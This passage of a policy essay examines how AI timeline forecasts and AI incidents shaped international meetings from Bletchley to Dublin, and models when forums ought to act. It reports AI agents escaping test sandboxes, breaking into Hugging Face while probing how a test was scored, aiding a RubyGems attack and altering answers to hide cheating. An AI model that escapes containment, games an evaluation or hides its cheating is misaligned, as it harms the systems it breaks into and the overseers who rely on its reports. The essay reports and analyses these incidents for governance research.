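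The text and its footnote describe the 1.2% figure differently. In the text, it is AI's contribution to productivity growth, and the people surveyed include economists, AI researchers and superforecasters. In the footnote, it is total productivity growth, and the median is that of the economists. If the footnote is right, AI's contribution could be only a small part of the 1.2%, because American productivity was already growing before companies used much AI.

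| Statement | Milestone | Date | Probability | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| von der Leyen, May 2025 | "Human reasoning" | "Next year" | None | None | None |
| UN panel, executive summary | Software tasks that take days or weeks | "Soon" | None | If the trend continues | "One study" |
| UN panel, section 3.1 | Agents that improve themselves | "Long-term" | None | None | None |
| UN panel, section 3.3 | American productivity growth | 2030 | Median | Separate figure for rapid AI progress | Survey cited |

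The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio also chairs, takes a third approach. It treats three paths as plausible until 2030. Progress might slow, perhaps because data or energy runs short, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically if AI starts to accelerate AI research. Governments can watch for signs of each path. For example, METR's finding in November that Anthropic's progress had doubled in pace, largely because of AI, is evidence for the third. But a finance ministry deciding how much to spend on each path also needs to know roughly how likely each one is.

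Information is also lost because careful reports take time. Planning for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* started in February 2025, a year before publication. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will publish its next annual report in time for a second global dialogue in New York in May 2027. According to its website, the panel also plans shorter briefs on fast-moving subjects. It may need them, because the AI Futures Project moved some of its forecast dates by three years in a single month.

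The UN report, the safety report and the paper on an intelligence explosion share contributors, including Bengio, and rely on many of the same measurements by METR and Epoch AI, so an error in METR's task suite could appear in all three. Ministers who find similar warnings in all three may think that separate groups reached those conclusions independently.

### Hearing it from the companies

Company leaders now also speak to forums directly, as they did at the Security Council. In June 2026 Amodei attended a session of the G7 summit in Evian, where von der Leyen called for closer cooperation between Europe and the United States on AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be strong partners in AI*. Direct contact lets political leaders ask what a forecast means, but it also removes the intermediaries who might have checked the forecast first.

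ICTbusiness' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus* reports that after the session, von der Leyen wrote on X that AI was "developing exponentially". She had replaced the date with a trend, which is easier to defend but still incomplete without a rate and a measure. On METR's data, AI's time horizon could grow tenfold in about ten months or in about 23, depending on the years used to estimate the trend. Growth is exponential in both cases, but a government that needs 18 months to pass a law would finish well after the tenfold increase in the first case and before it in the second.

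In her annual address to the European Parliament in September, von der Leyen pointed to AI agents that had escaped their test environments and warned of much more powerful hacking, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). She was no longer relying on a forecast date, and parliamentarians could check the incidents whatever they thought about AGI.

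She still relied on the heads of AI companies, but this time she told her audience so. Business Standard's *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) reports her saying that they had advised that it was time to slow down work on AI that improves itself, and that if the developers were clear about the danger, "then we should be too". Listeners could now decide how much to trust the source. A company that asks for a slowdown seems to be speaking against its own interest, although a leading company might also benefit if its rivals slowed down with it.

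### Why careful forecasts may not change policy

In *Powerless Predictions*, published about a month after *AI 2027*, the policy writer Anton Leicht tries to explain why detailed forecasts have had so little effect on policy. He describes a pipeline that runs from forecasting through political strategy to specific proposals and lobbying. He thinks many people work at either end, but almost nobody works in the middle, on what a forecast means for strategy.

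Leicht's main evidence is the campaign for AI safety rules in 2023 and 2024. He thinks campaigners failed to foresee that AI would become economically valuable and that governments would then lose interest in restricting it, as France did when it changed the direction of the AI summits. The campaigners worked closely with one side of American politics, and President Trump repealed his predecessor's order on AI. They also supported laws that covered models trained with more than a set amount of compute, a measure that became less accurate as methods changed. Leicht believes this imprecision contributed to the California governor's veto of SB 1047, an AI safety bill.

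Leicht considers two objections. Some policy professionals told him that people do the strategy work in private, but he doubts this because he would expect better results if they did. Others think an hour spent reacting to events is worth more than ten hours of preparation. Leicht replies that this may be true in other fields, but that an AI proposal can become obsolete before it is finished. Politicians also have few fixed positions on AI, so a shock can change their minds quickly. Campaigners then have only a short time to influence policy, so they must prepare beforehand.

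As a remedy, he proposes that each organisation bet on one specific prediction. A group that expects job losses to come first should build alliances with trade unions now, and a group that expects catastrophic misuse should prepare for that. A group that bets wrongly might become irrelevant, but if different groups make different bets, one of them should be ready.

The budget speech partly supports Leicht. Nobody had worked out what earlier AI would mean for EU spending, and von der Leyen used the forecast only to illustrate a proposal that she also justified with floods, war and the pandemic. But forecasts did have some influence in Brussels. Shrishak and Birhane point out that in its AI Continent plan, a strategy for building up European AI, the Commission expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". The Commission included this expectation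 without the forecasts' probabilities or definitions.

Some people do work between the forecasters and the policy forums. Negele and colleagues examined what their window of 2030 to 2040 for AGI would mean for Europe, but they finished six months after the budget speech, too late to help its writers. The UN panel could also fill part of the gap, but its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so it can't do the strategy work that Leicht says is missing.

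Leicht's own examples are less convincing as failures to use AI forecasts. Campaigners in 2023 could not have used a more accurate date for AGI to predict what France would do with its summit or who would win the American election. The compute thresholds are a better example, because people who followed AI methods could have expected the thresholds to become outdated. Leicht might answer that campaigners could also have foreseen how economic value would change governments' incentives. They could have, but they would have needed a political forecast as well as a technical one.

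His point about policy windows fits 2026 better. Von der Leyen's September speech came after a series of incidents, and she had proposals to offer, including joint work with Canada and Britain on testing models, verification and early warning. But governments do not have to bet on one trajectory to use these measures. Model testing and early warning can help against hacking, misuse or a loss of control, even if governments failed to predict which would come first.

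Betting on a single forecast also suits campaign groups better than policy forums. Suppose five dangers are equally likely to come first, and five groups each prepare for a different one. One group will be ready, and the other four may have to close. If all five follow the same fashionable forecast and prepare for the same danger, there is an 80% chance that none will be ready. The UN has only one General Assembly and the EU has only one Commission, so neither can spread the risk across several such bodies and let some fail.

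## What forums did after hearing the forecasts

Governments discussed advanced AI at eight notable international meetings between late 2023 and late 2026. For much of that time, safety received less attention as the forecast dates for transformative AI came closer. It should have received more if forecasts had set the agenda. Incidents and economic interests explain the agendas better, although a forecast can change how seriously people take an incident.

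| Forum | Forecasts then current | Recent events | Agenda | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | AI Impacts: 2060 | Release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Catastrophic risk | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU; a scientific report on AI safety |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Impacts: 2047; Musk: by the end of 2025, or within two years | Deepfake fraud and faked election messages | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Voluntary safety commitments from 16 companies |
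| Paris, February 2025 | AI Impacts: 2047; Altman: possibly before 2029 | A cheap, strong model from China's DeepSeek | Growth and access | Declaration without Britain and the United States |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Futures Project: 2029 to 2032 | Sexualised images of real people made with xAI's Grok | Development and access | Voluntary declaration |
| Geneva dialogue, July 2026 | Expert panel: 2050; Metaculus: mid-2028 for "weakly general AI" | AI agents' break-ins, mostly not yet public | Benefits, unequal access and severe risks | Discussion; second dialogue in May 2027 |
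| Security Council, 23 September 2026 | AI Impacts: 2042; Clark: likely self-training AI by the end of 2028 | Hugging Face and other break-ins by AI agents | Loss of control | Briefing without a decision |
| US–China talks, September 2026 | As for the Security Council | As for the Security Council | AI incidents and very advanced AI | A channel for incidents and a continuing dialogue |
| EU leaders in Dublin, 13 November 2026 | Metaculus: September 2027 for "weakly general AI"; Christiano: perhaps within 18 months | As for the Security Council | Competitiveness, social effects and safety | Investment plans; return to AI on 5 February 2027 |

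The forecasts concern different milestones, so their years are comparable only when they come from the same source. Eight meetings are too few for statistical analysis, and hosts chose most of the agendas. But comparing the meetings that were alike in important ways helps separate the possible causes.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At Bletchley Park, governments were mainly concerned with safety, including whether AI might "make humanity extinct", according to The Week's *The AI arms race*. Published surveys hardly suggested an emergency, since AI Impacts' most recent forecast was still 2060. But ChatGPT had been public for less than a year, and ministers could try it themselves. Hinton, a famous scientist, had also left Google that spring and said he no longer believed that AI cleverer than people was 30 to 50 years away. His change of mind probably made more of an impression than any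 survey.

The Paris summit fifteen months later seemed less worried even though forecasts had shortened, which suggests that forecasts were not decisive. AI Impacts' date had moved 13 years closer. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* notes that leaders of the top AI companies were warning that AGI might be in sight. Vincent Ginis, a professor in Brussels, wrote that news emerged in the week of the summit that Sam Altman had told President Trump AGI could arrive during his term, which ends in January 2029. Yet the summit's declaration mentioned safety only three times, according to The Week, and US Vice-President J.D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

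Economic interest better explains the Paris summit. A few weeks earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled American ones at a much lower reported cost, and many politicians concluded that their own countries could still compete. Von der Leyen used the summit to launch InvestAI, a programme meant to mobilise €200 billion.

South Korea had already begun this shift at the Seoul summit in May 2024, when it added innovation and inclusion to Britain's theme of safety. Even so, 16 companies promised there to publish plans for handling severe risks.

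By the time of the New Delhi summit, the AI Futures Project had moved its forecast dates later. This does not explain India's emphasis on development, because India had chosen its theme well before the change. Hosts usually plan a summit many months ahead, so a new forecast may affect the speeches without changing the programme.

### Geneva and the summer's incidents

The General Assembly had decided in 2025 to hold the Geneva dialogue, so it was not a response to a recent forecast or incident. Its membership and agenda were both broad. Before the meeting, co-chair Rein Tammsaar of Estonia said AI could be "a great equalizer" but that developing countries feared being left behind, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). His co-chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, pointed out that some countries still lacked reliable internet.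 Bengio warned that science could not rule out catastrophic harm from more capable AI.

A few days after the dialogue ended, OpenAI's agents escaped from the isolated environments of a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. METR investigated and found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

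Other incidents became public over the summer. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been involved in a May attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached real outside systems during similar tests. Some of these incidents happened before the Geneva dialogue, but the delegates could not consider them because the companies had not yet disclosed them.

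Control of AI was a much more prominent subject when governments gathered in New York that September. Aguirre (2026) describes the week in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI. On Monday, the UN's scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. On Tuesday, Guterres used his farewell address to call for "responsible pacing" of AI. The Security Council met the next day.

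France convened the meeting as holder of the Security Council's presidency that month. It had also hosted the Paris summit in February 2025, but that meeting was about growth, and this one, nineteen months later, was about loss of control. Forecasts cannot easily explain the change, because company leaders were already talking about imminent AGI at the time of the summit. The summer's incidents are a better explanation, and the Council's focus on threats to peace probably mattered too.

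The Council had discussed AI before, but this was its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, as cited by Stanciuc. Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Hugging Face head Clément Delangue spoke. In his speech, which he published as *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio called the dangers "imminent" but gave no date. As evidence, he cited what AI agents had already done, including launching coordinated cyberattacks and changing their answers to hide cheating. He acknowledged that many people suspected the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour.

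Incidents suited Bengio's purpose better than a forecast would have, because an ambassador who thought AGI was 30 years away could still accept that agents had broken into a company. His proposals did not depend on when AGI would arrive either. He wanted governments to license the most advanced AI, require developers to carry liability insurance, and agree on a common way to define and report incidents.

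Many Council members worried about intruding on the work of other UN bodies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told them, "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand." The meeting ended without a decision. A former OECD official wrote in IPS Journal that the Council should have considered the proposal by Finland, Norway and their partners, which included mandatory risk assessments before release and an international agency for the most advanced AI.

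The article also points out that governments can act quickly in a crisis. For example, they created the International Energy Agency soon after the 1973 oil shock. But that shock led to queues at petrol stations and higher prices for millions of voters. The attack on Hugging Face mainly harmed one company, which may be why it led to a meeting but not a new institution.

Two days after the Council met, the United States announced a narrower agreement with China. Axios reported that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, which Washington called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump had rejected international control of AI only that Tuesday, so the talks don't show that he had accepted the case for a slowdown. Rivals can want an emergency channel for AI even if they disagree about when AGI will arrive.

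Incidents were probably the main reason for the attention AI received that September, but forecasts were also changing. Metaculus users brought their date for "weakly general AI" forward by almost a year between late July, when the break-in was already public, and 26 October. The Council met between those dates, so some governments may have been reacting to shorter timelines. The incidents may also have helped shorten those timelines.

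Forecasts also affect how people interpret an incident. *Don’t believe the doomers* (Clark and Haeck, 2026) reports that many European technology leaders and security experts saw the fears voiced in Silicon Valley and at the UN as hype about a cybersecurity problem. On that view, the right response to the Hugging Face break-in is better security. Someone who expects far more capable agents within two years is more likely to see the same break-in as an early failure of control. If forecasters had not already warned that AI might escape human control, the attack might have been covered only as technology news.

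### What happened in Dublin

In late July, Semafor's *EU leaders to discuss AI later this year* reported that EU leaders planned to meet about AI. The cause of the Hugging Face attack had only just become public. Semafor attributed the meeting to longer-standing concerns, chiefly the economic and geopolitical pressure on Europe and a wish to depend less on American technology. The incidents therefore probably did not cause the meeting, though they may have affected what the leaders discussed.

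In his invitation letter, António Costa, the president of the European Council, said leaders would first talk with Mensch about competitiveness, dependence on foreign suppliers, clean energy and large-scale investment. They would then talk with Hinton about AI's wider effects, from children's rights and elections to cybersecurity, and about Europe's part in international cooperation on the safety of advanced AI. Costa gave AI's "rapid development" as the reason for the meeting and wrote that leaders should return to the subject in 2027 at the Belgian castle of Alden Biesen, according to dnoticias.pt's *Líderes reúnem-se na próxima semana em Dublin para debater Inteligência Artificial* (2026).

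A much more alarming forecast appeared in the week of the meeting. On the Monday, Christiano said in a Toronto lecture that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. In September he had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and the committee that has the final say on releases of new OpenAI models. On the Wednesday, Hinton said he would pass Christiano's 18-month warning on to the leaders and see how they reacted. Until then he had been scaring people by saying that AI might become cleverer than humans within ten years, and he called the shorter period "terrifying", in remarks that the website Freedom Bunker (2026) reproduces.

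The leaders had other priorities that Friday. American envoys had come to Dublin to meet President Zelensky, and EU leaders needed to decide who would represent Europe in peace talks with Russia. Latvia's prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, said on his way in that there were "much more important things" than AI, according to Antena 3's *Inteligența Artificială ar putea provoca apocalipsa*, a Romanian article that draws on Politico. A Microsoft outage had also disrupted EU institutions that Thursday and Friday, giving those worried about reliance on American technology a timely example.

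Public reports do not make clear whether Hinton passed on the 18-month figure. Interfax's *Лидеры стран ЕС обсудили в Дублине контроль передовых систем ИИ* reports that von der Leyen told reporters Hinton had strongly urged Europe to take the lead in creating a global system for governing AI. The remarks it quotes mention no date. The Romanian outlet Antena 3 writes that Hinton warned that AI's development might outpace people's ability to control it. Another Romanian report, Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” avertizează*, says he warned leaders of a takeover within three years, but the statements it quotes come from before the meeting, and the three-year estimate was Christiano's.

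Antena 3 also cites a European official who said the discussion had swung between AI's existential threat to humanity and its possible economic benefits. Another senior official admitted that the leaders were not experts. The leaders would have had good reason to be cautious about a date Hinton had taken from someone else's lecture. Jensen Huang, until recently the head of Nvidia, had said in September that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Huang was exaggerating, and he had made his fortune selling AI chips, but Hinton's mistake about radiologists was well known.

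The announcements afterwards were mostly about funding. Costa said that the EU's next long-term budget, especially its proposed European Competitiveness Fund, would play a decisive role. Von der Leyen said that Europe was planning seven AI "gigafactories" (very large data centres) and expected to mobilise about €30 billion for them, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). She said that "tech sovereignty" would need a total investment of €500 billion or more and promised a proposal for financing it. French President Emmanuel Macron announced a meeting of European technology leaders in Paris on 2 December.

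InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026) reports that Costa also called clear oversight a condition for public trust, and said the EU could use its experience with its AI Act to help shape international standards through the G7, the G20 and the UN. But he did not announce a new safety measure. Leaders would return to AI on 5 February 2027, and a social summit later that year would focus on AI's effects on society, The Brussels Times reports.

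Most of this was already in Costa's letter, including the emphasis on investment and the plan to return to the subject in 2027. Hinton's warning cannot have caused decisions that officials had planned the week before. At most, the meeting set a date for a previously unscheduled discussion at Alden Biesen.

The modest result does not prove that leaders dismissed him either. The Irish presidency's *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government* says the format is for open discussion and strategic reflection, so nobody should have expected new laws. Some leaders might have left much more worried than they sounded in public.

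If AI cleverer than people might arrive within 18 months, it could come by May 2028. The leaders' next discussion was twelve weeks away, about 15% of that period. The next EU budget does not start until January 2028, so money from the Competitiveness Fund could begin to arrive only in the last four or five months. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* that the gigafactory plan has also made little progress, because governments disagree about how much of that budget should go to competitiveness. These plans make sense for a long competition with the United States and China, but they are poorly suited to an emergency that might be over before most of the data centres are running.

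The contrast with the Security Council also shows that incidents only partly explain what forums did. The two meetings were only seven weeks apart, and the leaders who met in Dublin knew about the same break-ins and had heard an even more alarming forecast, yet they gave most of their public attention to competitiveness. Incidents seem to have helped get a safety session onto the programme, while the European Council's concern with the economy determined what received the most emphasis.

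### One forecast, several agendas

People who expect very capable AI soon often want opposite policies. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry. He concluded that companies should coordinate the pace of progress and let outside evaluators work inside them, and that governments should cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Four days after the essay, Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the Commission president had taken up the idea. Aguirre goes further, calling for every country to halt work on AI that improves itself and to shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements.

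The Trump administration also heard short timelines, including Altman's, but it mostly wanted to move faster. If AGI could arrive during this presidency, the president could be the one to secure it for the United States. The administration's main concession to safety that September was an agreement with leading American technology companies, which The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* describes as a voluntary, non-binding code of conduct.

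In Europe, short timelines have become an argument for public money. In mid-June, a group of European AI researchers published *Europe 2031*, a fictional account of a continent that fails to respond to AI in time. According to The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, in the final stage the US vice-president demands control of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. The EU gives in after Washington threatens to cut Europe off from American computing power. The researchers call for "the most ambitious political agenda in the history of post-war Europe".

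*Europe 2031* may have had more influence than any survey. Gizmodo's *Yet another piece of AI-pilled speculative fiction has gone dangerously viral*, which is critical of the scenario, cites a report in The Guardian that members of the European Parliament had read the scenario and that it had informed unofficial British–German talks. News of the EU leaders' plan to meet on AI came about a month after the scenario was published. The timing is only weak evidence that the scenario prompted the plan, since European governments had worried about dependence on American technology for years. But forecasts might affect agendas more when somebody turns them into a story about a familiar fear, such as losing a national champion.

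Jim Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, has used a deadline very similar to Christiano's. He estimated that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Hohmann's *EU pushing militarized AI despite poor U.S. track record*, a blog post hostile to the EU's plans. A report by Snabe calls for investment in areas including AI-enabled combat systems and autonomous drones. Christiano and Snabe are forecasting different events, but a minister could hear "18 months" given as a reason both to slow AI down and to put it into weapons.

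Commercial interests also influence what people recommend. Mensch, whose company sells European AI models, rejects the idea that Europe should stop competing to build the most advanced ones. Freedom Bunker suspects that the largest American companies could gain from a slowdown because it would also hold back the freely available models catching up with them.

### Whether short timelines feed a race

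Some critics think warnings of imminent AGI help to bring it about sooner and with fewer safeguards. If leaders believe that a decisive technology is two years away, they may fund it more heavily and tolerate more risk so that a rival doesn't get it first. Their rivals see this and do the same.

Something similar happened in the late 1950s, when many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was about to have far more long-range missiles than the United States. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful, but fear of a "missile gap" had already strengthened support for a large American build-up. The Soviet Union then expanded its own arsenal, so the mistaken forecast contributed to an arms race.

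A simple calculation can show when a short timeline would have this effect. Suppose a government is deciding whether to speed up its AI programme. Its expected benefit is:

*p* × (*g* × *V* − *d* × *L*) − *C*

The chance that AGI arrives during the planning period is *p*. Speeding up raises the country's chance of being first by *g* and the chance of a disaster by *d*. Being first is worth *V*, a disaster would cause a loss of *L*, and the faster programme costs *C*.

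Suppose being first has a value of 100, a disaster −1,000 and the programme −3. Speeding up raises the country's chance of being first by 20 percentage points. It also raises the chance of a disaster, by 5 points if the rival is holding back but by only 1 point if the rival is already racing, because much of the danger then exists anyway. The table gives the expected benefit of speeding up for Anna's 13% chance that AGI arrives within three years and for a 50% chance.

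| | 13% chance of AGI | 50% chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Rival holds back | −6.9 | −18 |
| Rival races | −1.7 | +2 |

The shorter timeline makes racing worthwhile if the rival is racing, but even less attractive if the rival holds back, because a disaster also becomes more likely. The numbers are invented, and a government that thought the danger was exaggerated would use a much smaller *L* and might race in either case. But the example shows why persuading each government separately that AGI is near and dangerous might not slow any of them down, since each also needs some assurance that the others will slow down.

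This is presumably why Amodei combined his warning with proposals for outside evaluators and cooperation between companies and countries. The channel between Washington and Beijing is a much weaker assurance. It might help the two governments handle an accident, but reporting incidents does not commit either to slowing down.

It is hard to measure how much forecasts have contributed to the race. Companies would compete for customers and investors even if everyone expected AGI in 2050. Europe would also have reasons to want its own data centres. Von der Leyen said in Dublin that only 37% of EU businesses used AI in 2025, and a Microsoft outage causes problems regardless of when people expect AGI. The Paris summit took up investment after DeepSeek's success had shown how quickly a competitor could catch up. Commercial and national rivalry probably explain most of the race, while short timelines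 make it more urgent and give people who already wanted more money a better argument for it.

Bengio told the Security Council that the race was "not a law of nature" but the result of the companies' choices. He may be right that they could slow down, though a company that did so alone might lose its place to a less careful one. Presenting the threat as shared can reduce the danger of a self-fulfilling warning, and Bengio did this by saying that everyone loses the race and that no Council member could contain the threat alone. Snabe's deadline, by contrast, was for overtaking a rival.

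Keeping short timelines out of international forums would not remove the incentive to race. The heads of AI companies already expect transformative AI soon, and at least one has privately shared his view with the US president. Governments that did not hear the forecasts would find it harder to judge why the companies were hurrying, and would have less reason to negotiate limits with one another. The objection that short timelines encourage racing is a better argument against presenting a forecast as a deadline for winning, especially to one government at a time.

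## Whether a forecast should decide when a forum acts

EU leaders left Dublin planning to discuss AI again twelve weeks later. How much such a delay matters depends partly on when transformative AI might arrive, but also on how long a policy takes to put in place, how much good it would do and the drawbacks of starting too soon.

### The cost of waiting

A policy's lead time, *L*, runs from the decision to start until the policy takes effect. Suppose a policy brings a benefit *B* if it is in place before AI reaches some milestone, and no benefit if it comes later. *F*(*t*) is the probability that the milestone arrives within *t* years. A forum that starts now has a 1 − *F*(*L*) chance of being in time. If it waits *D* years, the chance falls to 1 − *F*(*L* + *D*), so the expected loss from waiting is:

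*B* × [*F*(*L* + *D*) − *F*(*L*)]

Starting now makes sense if this loss is larger than *C*, the added downside of starting now instead of later. *C* includes the extra money and staff time, the harm a badly designed rule might do, and the value of what the forum would learn by waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how companies adopt AI, describes the standard economic result that a company should usually require more than a small expected profit before making an irreversible investment with an uncertain return. If a licensing system would cost 10, and there is a 30% chance that two more years of research would show it to be useless, being able to find out first is worth 3.

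The table gives an example with a lead time of three years and a delay of two. The short and long forecasts are invented. Anna and Ben are the forecasters from the earlier example.

| Forecast | Arrival within 3 years | Arrival within 5 years | Start now if *B* is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50% | 70% | 5 × *C* |
| Long | 5% | 9% | 25 × *C* |
| Anna | 13% | 21% | 13 × *C* |
| Ben | 0.8% | 2.3% | 69 × *C* |

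Under the short forecast, waiting raises the chance of being too late by 20 percentage points, so the benefit has to be more than five times the extra cost. Under the long forecast, waiting raises the chance by only 4 points. Anna and Ben have the same median, but Ben needs a benefit about five times as large as Anna does before he should start. The decision depends on the chance that the milestone arrives in the two years between the earlier and later finishing dates, which can't be worked out from a median alone.

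People with very different timelines can still agree on what to do. If the benefit is 100 times the extra cost, starting now is better under all four forecasts, and if it is only three times the cost, waiting is better under all four. Disagreement about dates affects the decision only when the ratio is between those extremes. Estimates of how much harm a policy would prevent can easily differ by more than a factor of five, so a forum may gain more from discussing the size of the benefit than the date.

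But high stakes do not justify every precaution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models and checked by researchers, warns that people can defend almost any safety spending by pointing to a possible catastrophe. The benefit in the formula is only the expected loss that a particular policy prevents. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 10,000 and a policy lowers its probability by 0.1 percentage points, the benefit is 10.

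### How long policies take

Lead times for AI policy range from about a year to most of a decade.

| Measure | Start | In place | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | Bletchley summit, November 2023 | First full report, January 2025 | 14 months |
| Three AI provisions in US federal law | Proposal | Enactment | 14 to 22 months |
| UN scientific panel | Mandate, September 2024 | First full report, due by May 2027 | 32 months |
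| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk AI | Proposal, April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 8 months |

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, the UN's member states agreed to create a scientific panel that would only give advice. According to the panel's FAQ page, they took another 11 months to adopt the resolution that established it. An open call then drew more than 2,600 applications, the General Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026, and the panel first met in March. It produced a preliminary report in four months, but the first comprehensive one is not due until 2027, according to a press release from the United Nations (2026). If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it will grow 256-fold between the 2024 agreement and the comprehensive report.

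The American provisions were minor. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) gives 435 days for a measure on systems used against human trafficking, 445 for one on training government buyers in AI and 664 for one that mentions AI in flood research. These figures stop at enactment, so they exclude the time agencies needed to carry out the measures.

The EU's duties for high-risk AI show that a lead time can grow after a law has passed. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, as *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) notes. Starting early still helped the EU regulate general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific duties for these models, but lawmakers added some during the negotiations. Those duties began to apply in August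 2025, probably sooner than if the EU had needed a new law.

Governments can act faster without legislation, but the result may not last. *Between Niti and Nyaya* compares how governments have given people a right to challenge decisions made with AI. Canada did so through a directive that the executive can amend at any time, while its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025. A forum that expects AGI in two years might prefer a directive, and one that expects it in 15 has more reason to want a statute.

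Treaties may be the hardest to speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that new institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and that even superintelligent AI might not shorten this much. AI could help scientists produce evidence faster, but governments would still have to agree and parliaments to ratify. Treaties may also fail. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), most of the experts consulted on European AI policy thought strong global governance by 2030 was very desirable but much less likely. If a treaty has a one in five chance of coming into force, its expected benefit is a fifth of the benefit it would have in force.

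### When a shorter timeline argues against a policy

Expecting AGI sooner makes slow policies more urgent only up to a point. The next table uses three forecasters who each think the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year. It shows how large a policy's benefit must be, as a multiple of the extra cost, to justify starting now instead of in two years.

| Yearly chance of AGI | Lead time of 6 months | Lead time of 3 years | Lead time of 6 years 8 months |
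|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 11 | 136 |
| 20% | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| 4.5% (Anna) | 12 | 13 | 15 |

People who expect AGI very soon have the strongest reason to start a six-month policy at once, but the weakest reason to start one that takes as long as the EU's high-risk rules. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving each year, the slower policy has about a 1% chance of being ready in time, so starting it promptly hardly helps. Anna expects AGI much later, so she has a much better reason to start it.

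### What the formula leaves out

Late policies may still help. A liability law, for example, could reduce the harm from very capable AI even if it came into force a year after the milestone. If a late policy keeps half of its benefit however late it is, waiting loses only half as much, so the required benefit in the first example rises from 5 to 10 times the cost under the short forecast and from 25 to 50 times under the long one. But there is then more reason to start a slow policy, since it will probably do some good whenever it arrives.

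Many policies also bring benefits before the milestone. Rules on reporting AI incidents would have been useful in the summer of 2026, when companies took weeks or months to disclose break-ins by their agents. If these earlier benefits at least match the drawbacks of starting now, *C* is zero or less and a forum doesn't need a forecast.

The formula also assumes that policy cannot change the date. Government investment might bring AGI closer, and limits on AI development might postpone it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines whether a regulator can cap the monthly risk of an irreversible loss of control without delaying any AI milestone by more than 12 months. In Gan's main scenario, the final stage of development takes 18 months at full speed, so it can last at most 30 months under the regulator's limit. Researchers must cut the risk from the final model by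 a factor of 57, or about 5.8 halvings. If a company devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the full reduction takes about 17 months.

That fits within the 30 months only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. If it is less productive, no policy can keep both promises. Nobody has measured this productivity, and Gan based the scenario on the AI Futures Project's judgements. A year's delay could therefore remove much of the danger or very little of it. Slower development also leaves society exposed for longer to whatever danger the existing models pose.

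### The evidence dilemma

The value of learning is central to the evidence dilemma, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) named. Waiting too long to act is dangerous, but measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, quotes the safety report's description of the dilemma.

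The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* adds that governments which act too early can entrench measures that don't work. The outdated compute thresholds in early AI laws are an example. Other harms from early rules are hard to see. Sarma and colleagues mention compliance costs that large companies can afford more easily than start-ups, and research that nobody pursues because of the rules. No one can count inventions that never happened, so governments may underestimate this loss.

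A forum can safely wait for clear evidence of a danger only if the time between that evidence and the harm is longer than the forum's lead time. If the evidence appears 12 months before the harm, a 14-month process that starts then will finish two months late, and one as slow as the UN panel's will finish 20 months late.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper on what AI developers can do about severe risks, applies a similar distinction. It rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm would be severe, but recommends putting off work on some risks that depend on abilities AI does not yet have, because safeguards are easier to design once people understand how an ability works and because AI usually improves without large sudden jumps. But gradual progress can still be fast, and if AI passes through the same steps in half the time, a government gets half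 as much warning. METR's report on Anthropic suggests that the pace there has already doubled.

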